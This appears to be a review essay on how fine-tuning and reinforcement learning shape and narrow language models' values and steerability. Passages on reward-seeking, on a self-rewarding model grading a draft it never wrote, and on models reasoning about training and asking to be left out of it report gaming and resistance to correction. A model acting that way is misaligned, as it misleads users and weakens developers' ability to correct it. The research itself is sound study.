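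One possible explanation is where the bias came from. Roe and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Ren and colleagues (2024), which treats each generation as a learner that combines new data with its own prior leanings. In that framework, repeated training is guaranteed to amplify biases already in the prior. The original model doesn't share a planted trait, so every restart works against it. If GPT-2 already had a political lean before the first round, its own leanings and its training data would have pushed the same way. In that case, the fading of a planted trait is weak evidence that a bias already in the original model would also fade.

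In *Subliminal learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that one model can also pick up a trait from another's output even though the data never explicitly mentions it. Suppose a developer tries to remove a trait related to luck by deleting every generated reply that mentions luck, omens or fortune. The remaining replies might still pass the trait to the next model, so reading the data for signs of a trait is not a reliable way to remove it.

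Cloud and colleagues, however, studied a single transfer between models, so their results don't show whether a trait would grow over repeated rounds. A trait compounds only if each transfer strengthens it. The traits that persisted for 20 rounds in the idempotence study were visible in the replies, so a trait carried by hidden signals might fade sooner.

### Which stage sets a model's views?

If imitation mostly preserves what it is given, the first data a model imitates should matter a lot. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tested this by tracking the positions models took on contested topics during training. It defines a model's value on a topic as the model's average probability of supporting, opposing or staying neutral on it. For example, a model that answers "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" by defending immigration takes a supportive stance on immigration.

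The test set has 550 questions on 11 topics. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the stances. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them. This method measures views expressed in free-form answers, which is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice survey, but it doesn't test how a model would act on those views during a task.

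Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models more neutral because its text passed on GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral, refusal-like answers.

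The researchers then ran preference training on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of ranked replies. They compared DPO, PPO (a common RLHF algorithm) and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a frozen reference model). The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive stance, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
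| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference training does little to alter the values set by fine-tuning. Their results only loosely support this conclusion. SimPO's 27-point shift on climate change is larger than Alpaca's 15-point shift on immigration, and DPO, which appears to have no effect in the table, reduced neutrality by 10 to 13 points on all three topics. Preference training mostly made models less neutral, and only DPO also noticeably increased opposition.

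Their explanation for the limited change is more convincing. In standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected replies express nearly the same values, so comparing them gives little information about which values to adopt. When the team built pairs that deliberately contrasted in values, preference training reshaped the models' stances, and the result depended on the algorithm. The continual DPO experiment on traits was designed with such a contrast, taking its preferred replies from a model with the trait and its rejected replies from a model without it.

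### Traits that spread because they go with reward

A trait can grow even if nobody rewards it. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor w that averages 1, as in the earlier account of reward-driven selection. If s is how strongly an output shows the trait, the average changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait during copying. Under plain imitation, w is 1 for every output, so the selection term is zero and only imperfect copying and sampling error can change the trait.

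Suppose a model opens 30% of its mathematics answers with a cheerful remark. The cheerful answers are right 60% of the time and the others 50%, perhaps because cheerfulness correlates with a more careful style. Training only on the right answers raises the cheerful share to 34%, although tone isn't used to select them. If the same gap in accuracy held for new problems in every round, the share would reach 73% after ten rounds.

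*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this account with GRPO. In its simplest experiment, a policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and the reward depended on a hidden measure of quality. Although the traits played no part in the reward, those that correlated positively with it became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer. Further experiments apply the same equation to traits of small language models' replies and internal activations.

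The speed of the change also depends on how common a behavior is at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule for GRPO in which a behavior's gain per batch is proportional to its frequency times its average advantage. If replies with the behavior score g standard deviations above the alternatives and make up a share q of the group, their average advantage is (1 − q)g. The change in log-odds is then proportional to

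$$g\,q\,(1-q)$$

For the same g, the log-odds of a behavior found in half of all replies rise about 25 times as fast as those of a behavior found in 1% of them. The fine-tuned checkpoint therefore helps predict the change, because it sets q. But *Beam Model Technical Report*, which draws on 318 post-training runs, also found that reinforcement learning can greatly change how often alignment-relevant behaviors occur. Combining the starting frequency with the advantage under the reward gave more accurate predictions. This is compatible with *Value Drifts*, since a view that earns no more reward than its opposite has g near zero, so its frequency should hardly change, however common it is.

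*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and van der Weij and colleagues report checking it on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, at the same total compute, favors strategies that work across many environments.

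Reward-seeking is one worrying strategy of this kind. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even if its users wanted something else. A trick that works in a single coding environment is reinforced only when that environment comes up, but reward-seeking can be reinforced in every environment. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking can likewise become dominant even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough.

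The evidence from actual language models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. That was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that RLVR always produces reward-seeking.

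Chance can decide which trait grows when the reward comes from the model itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had Qwen3.5-2B grade its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and trained it with GRPO on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. All 60 runs started from the same model, which had always identified itself as Qwen, but they produced noticeably different models. Some claimed human-like feelings or expressed love for the universe, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another gave itself full marks for a draft it had not written.

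Zhong calls this a toy project, and many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed to be conscious. These problems cast less doubt on the variety of outcomes. A trait's average over 60 runs might hardly change even if some trait took over in every run. Averages over the Gaussian lineages were misleading in the same way.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

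A model can also change its behavior without training by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and tools to draft a new version, test it in conversations, and either adopt it or stop. Depending on the run, Stroganov told the model to become better, to become happier, or to do anything at all. There were 54 runs, nine per model.

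Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and remained through repeated edits, though the wording changed. How long editing continued depended mainly on the model. The two Claude models ended every run by stating that no further changes were needed. Claude Opus 4.5 usually did this after one to three rounds, while GPT-4o did it in only one of its nine runs.

The result is limited evidence about persistence, because values have little chance to drift in three rounds and the evidence on more than 100 edits comes from a single GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended by hand. The study also measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved under them. Those measurements depend on the coding, which counted safety as a value only if a prompt embraced it as a good. Safety therefore didn't count as a value for the Claude models, which wrote it into their prompts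 as a rule to follow.

Most importantly, no weights changed. The same trained model wrote every version of the prompt, so it could restore values that an earlier edit had dropped. This resembles restarting from the original model in every round, a setup in which planted traits rarely grew.

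## Does narrowing make a model's values harder to steer or correct?

In controlled experiments, heavy one-sided training made models much harder to steer away from the trained view, but a little further training reversed most of this effect. There is less evidence that narrowing makes values resist later training, and it comes mainly from calculations about rare replies and experiments on skills such as mathematics.

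Steering changes a model's replies within one conversation, for example by telling it to answer as a committed collectivist would. Correction changes the model itself through further training.

Training may make a model's values harder to correct by concentrating its behavior until views it used to express become very rare. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies a model produces, so it can't bring back a view that has almost vanished, and the view that replaced it persists. This is welcome if the surviving value is sound, such as refusing to help build a weapon, but harmful if it is a mistake that developers notice too late, such as praising every poem a user submits.

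### Training towards one side of a value

The most direct evidence on concentration comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026), which trained models to favor one side of everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that GPT-4 wrote around six dimensions of cultural difference, such as collectivism versus individualism and comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for predictability. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end, or pole, of a dimension. In one, a traveler can either fix every stop in advance or decide along the way.

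For each dimension, the team trained one copy of a model towards each pole. They held out all questions about work and family, plus a third of the rest, and used these unseen questions to take three measurements. The default is how often the model picks the trained pole when the prompt doesn't mention a perspective. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model can follow both the instruction to answer from one pole and the instruction to answer from the other, so a model that ignores the instructions scores 0%, not 50%. Recognition is the share of questions on which the model can tell which action matches each pole's description.

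The table shows averages for Llama-3.1 over its 12 runs. The last row is a repair described below.

| Stage | Default on the trained pole | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After fine-tuning towards one pole | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition alone | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the first change default collapse and the second steerability loss. Both carried over almost fully to work and family and also appeared in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4.

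The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. Another model judged these answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested pole. When told to argue for the pole that training opposed, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before fine-tuning and 5.12 after. In multiple-choice questions, the same fine-tuned models almost never chose that pole's action. Since the training used only multiple-choice questions, part of this near-total loss is probably specific to that format.

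A model can remain steerable even when its default collapses. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained with DPO, its default collapsed almost completely at every setting of β, the weight that keeps a model close to its starting point. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05.

However, a stronger pull towards the starting model does not reliably protect steerability. In Llama models trained with RLHF, the loss of steerability in free-form answers depended on how long the models were trained. Models with a stronger pull (β = 0.1) ended with an average score of 4.31, lower than the 5.38 for models with a weaker pull (β = 0.001).

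Disagreement in the preference data gave little protection either. When a quarter of the labels favored the opposing pole, models trained at β = 0.001 chose the majority's pole 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous labels. The reward model had learned to score the majority's pole higher on most questions, and training with a weak penalty amplifies even small differences in reward. When the labels were split 55 to 45, the models chose the majority's pole 70% of the time.

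### Can't or won't?

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which action fits the requested view, or because it gives its trained answer even though it can. Dierking and colleagues found mostly the first kind of failure. Steering rarely succeeded on multiple-choice questions where the model couldn't identify the fitting action. On a smaller set of questions, the model identified that action but didn't choose it.

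They then trained the collapsed Llama models only to identify which action matched which description. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% after a few updates, while the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. The main exception was one run in which the default dropped to 35%. Free-form steerability also recovered to slightly above its original level, though one model gave few valid answers.

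The quick recovery, which extended to work and family questions, suggests that one-sided training had suppressed the models' grasp of the opposing view without erasing it. It doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, because the recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts and practice on one task may have carried over to the other.

A smaller experiment on political survey questions weakens the evidence for this link. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards the majority positions of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition then raised both to about 65%.

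### When reinforcement learning can't find the alternative

Suppose a model now praises almost every poem, and a candid reply to a weak one has a probability of 0.0001. The chance that a group of 16 samples contains a candid reply is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{16} \approx 0.0016$$

That is 0.16%, or about one group in 625. If the probability were 1%, about one group in seven would contain a candid reply. In a group without one, all 16 replies may get the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. When a candid reply is the only one rewarded, its advantage is 3.87, so it has a large effect on the update.

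Reinforcement learning can also strengthen behavior that a model doesn't sample for a particular prompt. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding candor about essays or business plans may also make it more candid about poems. Such transfer occurred in the cultural-value experiments, where training on questions about topics such as travel changed the answers to questions about families. A graded reward can also move the model towards candor in steps, if some of the 16 replies praise the poem less extravagantly than others and score higher.

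Supervised fine-tuning avoids the sampling problem, because a person or another model can write the missing reply. DPO can also use pairs of replies that the model didn't write. When the target is a token with probability p, supervised fine-tuning raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, while ordinary policy gradient changes it, on average, in proportion to p times the advantage. At p = 0.0001, the fine-tuning update is therefore near its maximum, and the average policy gradient update is close to zero.

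Dierking and colleagues' results fit this contrast. Some of their models began with a clear lean towards one pole, and fine-tuning towards the other reversed it early in the first pass through the data. But under RLHF at β = 0.1, the model kept its original lean on four of the six dimensions, whichever pole the reward favored. The penalty probably outweighed the small differences in reward, and a developer could reduce that kind of resistance by lowering β. Missing samples can't explain the resistance, because the researchers calculated the expected reward over both answers exactly instead of sampling.

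If a model is still steerable, developers can use its own replies to correct it. For example, they can tell it to be candid, collect the candid replies and train it to give them without the instruction. Li and Gu's abstention experiment used a similar idea. If the model can no longer follow the instruction, developers have to find the examples elsewhere, so losing steerability can also make correction harder.

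By the same arithmetic, narrowing gives sound values some protection. If a model almost never gives dangerous advice, later reinforcement learning on other tasks will rarely reward such advice by accident. Narrowing offers little protection against someone who fine-tunes the model on dangerous advice, because that training doesn't depend on the model's own outputs.

### Models that are slow to learn a second task

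Petrenko and colleagues tested whether low entropy makes a model worse at learning something new. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, then trained the best checkpoint on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, and they repeated the experiment with the two stages reversed. In both orders, models trained with GRPO did clearly worse in the second stage than models trained with REPO or with DAPO, which uses Clip-Higher. The results are averages over three runs.

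Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the GRPO models had lost the ability to explore. The result fits this explanation, but each method appears to have been used in both stages of training. If so, some of the difference could come from the second-stage algorithm rather than from how the first stage changed the model. Training every checkpoint with the same second-stage algorithm would separate the two effects.

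Too much supervised fine-tuning has a similar effect. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for either 2 or 32 passes through the same mathematics examples before training it with GRPO. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO | Score before GRPO | Score after GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
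| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly reset | not given | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The model with 32 passes started slightly ahead and finished behind. During GRPO, its parameters changed less even though its gradients were larger. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that later rewards no longer change the model effectively.

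Their remedy averages the overtrained model's parameters with the original's, then resets the small share of neurons that contribute most to its overconfident predictions. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, so it accounts for most of the recovery. The reset made the model worse at first but better able to learn.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of narrow outputs, because entropy wasn't all that changed over 32 passes. The parameters also moved much further from the original model, some by very large amounts. Thirty-two passes at a constant learning rate is also deliberately extreme. In a second experiment, on a larger model that used tools, the overtrained version finished only 1.3 points behind, at 52.5 compared with 53.8.

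Both studies concern skills, and values may behave differently. A model learning AppWorld has to discover sequences of actions that it may never have produced. A model that flatters users can usually write a critical review already and only has to do so more often, which should be easier to learn. But a value that fails to change may be harder to notice than a skill that stops improving, which developers can see from a benchmark score. Neither study trained a value into a model, let entropy collapse to different degrees and then measured how much training it took to reverse the value.

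A model could also resist correction without any narrowing, if it takes account of how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, that an action could be reinforced and become more likely later. It seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published similar examples from the reinforcement learning of an internal model. In some, the model avoided behavior that training could reinforce, or asked for certain outputs to be left out of training. In others, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. These are isolated observations, and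 none shows that a model successfully resisted correction.

### Similar answers from different models

If one model has lost a perspective, a user could ask another model, and a developer could use that other model to write corrective examples. Both remedies depend on models differing from each other.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how similar these were. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

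When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that formed two main clusters. The larger one compared time to a river, and the smaller one compared it to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs usually answered different requests, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they are not a matched baseline. Two people writing about the same iPhone case would also use many of the same words. The metaphors and the duplicated text are better evidence that the models converge.

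The study doesn't measure values, and models that use the same metaphor can still express different views on immigration. The cause of the similarity is also unclear, since the companies don't publish their training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on synthetic text, which would fit the earlier finding that models learning from a common pool become more alike. Whatever the cause, corrective examples from several companies' models may be less varied than one would expect from the number of models.

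People could write the missing examples, but a reward model may then score them too low. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set. Reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A reward model built around one idea of a good answer can push training back towards the same narrow range.

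### Keeping several perspectives available

Dierking and colleagues' proposal, stance-distribution matching, lets a developer state how often each perspective should appear. Training still maximizes reward and charges the model for moving away from the base model. It also charges the model for departing from the stated mix, with a weight that can be called κ. If ordinary RLHF would give perspective v a share p(v) and the developer's target is q(v), the best policy gives it a share proportional to

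$$p(v)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; q(v)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

Suppose a model trained with ordinary RLHF would express one view 99% of the time and its opposite 1%, and the target is an even split. The shares become 91% and 9% when κ equals β, and 61% and 39% when κ is nine times β. The relative probabilities of replies within each perspective don't change, so in theory the method doesn't replace better arguments with worse ones on the same side.

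With κ fixed, a perspective in the target no longer disappears just because β becomes very small, though a large reward gap can still make it rare. In two preliminary tests, the method moved a Llama model towards a rewarded pole on one dimension while bringing its mix of views on another closer to the target. No one has tested whether it also preserves steerability.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the distribution of answers in US opinion surveys. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's distribution and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But a copy trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively, which suggests that training a model to match human variety in one task can reduce its variety in another.

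Other methods leave the model unchanged and put examples of a group's views in the prompt. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) generates these examples without asking anyone in the group. It assumes that a group's views are coherent, and uses a base model to search for a set of answers that are each predictable from the others. With these examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the most common answers in different countries 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% with examples from actual survey results. With equally accurate but less coherent examples, the model's accuracy was about eight points lower.

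The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or US political independents, and results for Brazil got worse. It can only recover views that the base model learned, and the model answering the question must still be steerable enough to use the examples. Developers who want to use the method have a reason to keep their base models.

Not every question calls for several perspectives. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default when the model knows nothing about the user, provided context can override it. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns the user is vegan.

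The case for narrowness is stronger for serious dangers. A model that helps with one in 10,000 requests to make a nerve agent would give 100 harmful replies in a million such requests, and a user's stated values don't justify giving more. Stance-distribution matching can allow for this because it applies the target mix only to topics the developer selects. The developer still needs to be able to correct the default through training, since a rule against discussing poisons could also turn away a parent whose child has swallowed bleach.

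Restoring steerability could weaken a safety default. A model that screens messages for dangerous advice has to recognize such advice but should not write it. In the cultural-value experiments, training models only on recognition also made them follow instructions to take the opposing side. If safety training works the same way, teaching a model to identify harmful answers could make it easier to steer into giving them. Dierking and colleagues tested only questions on which both answers were reasonable, so their results don't show whether this happens.
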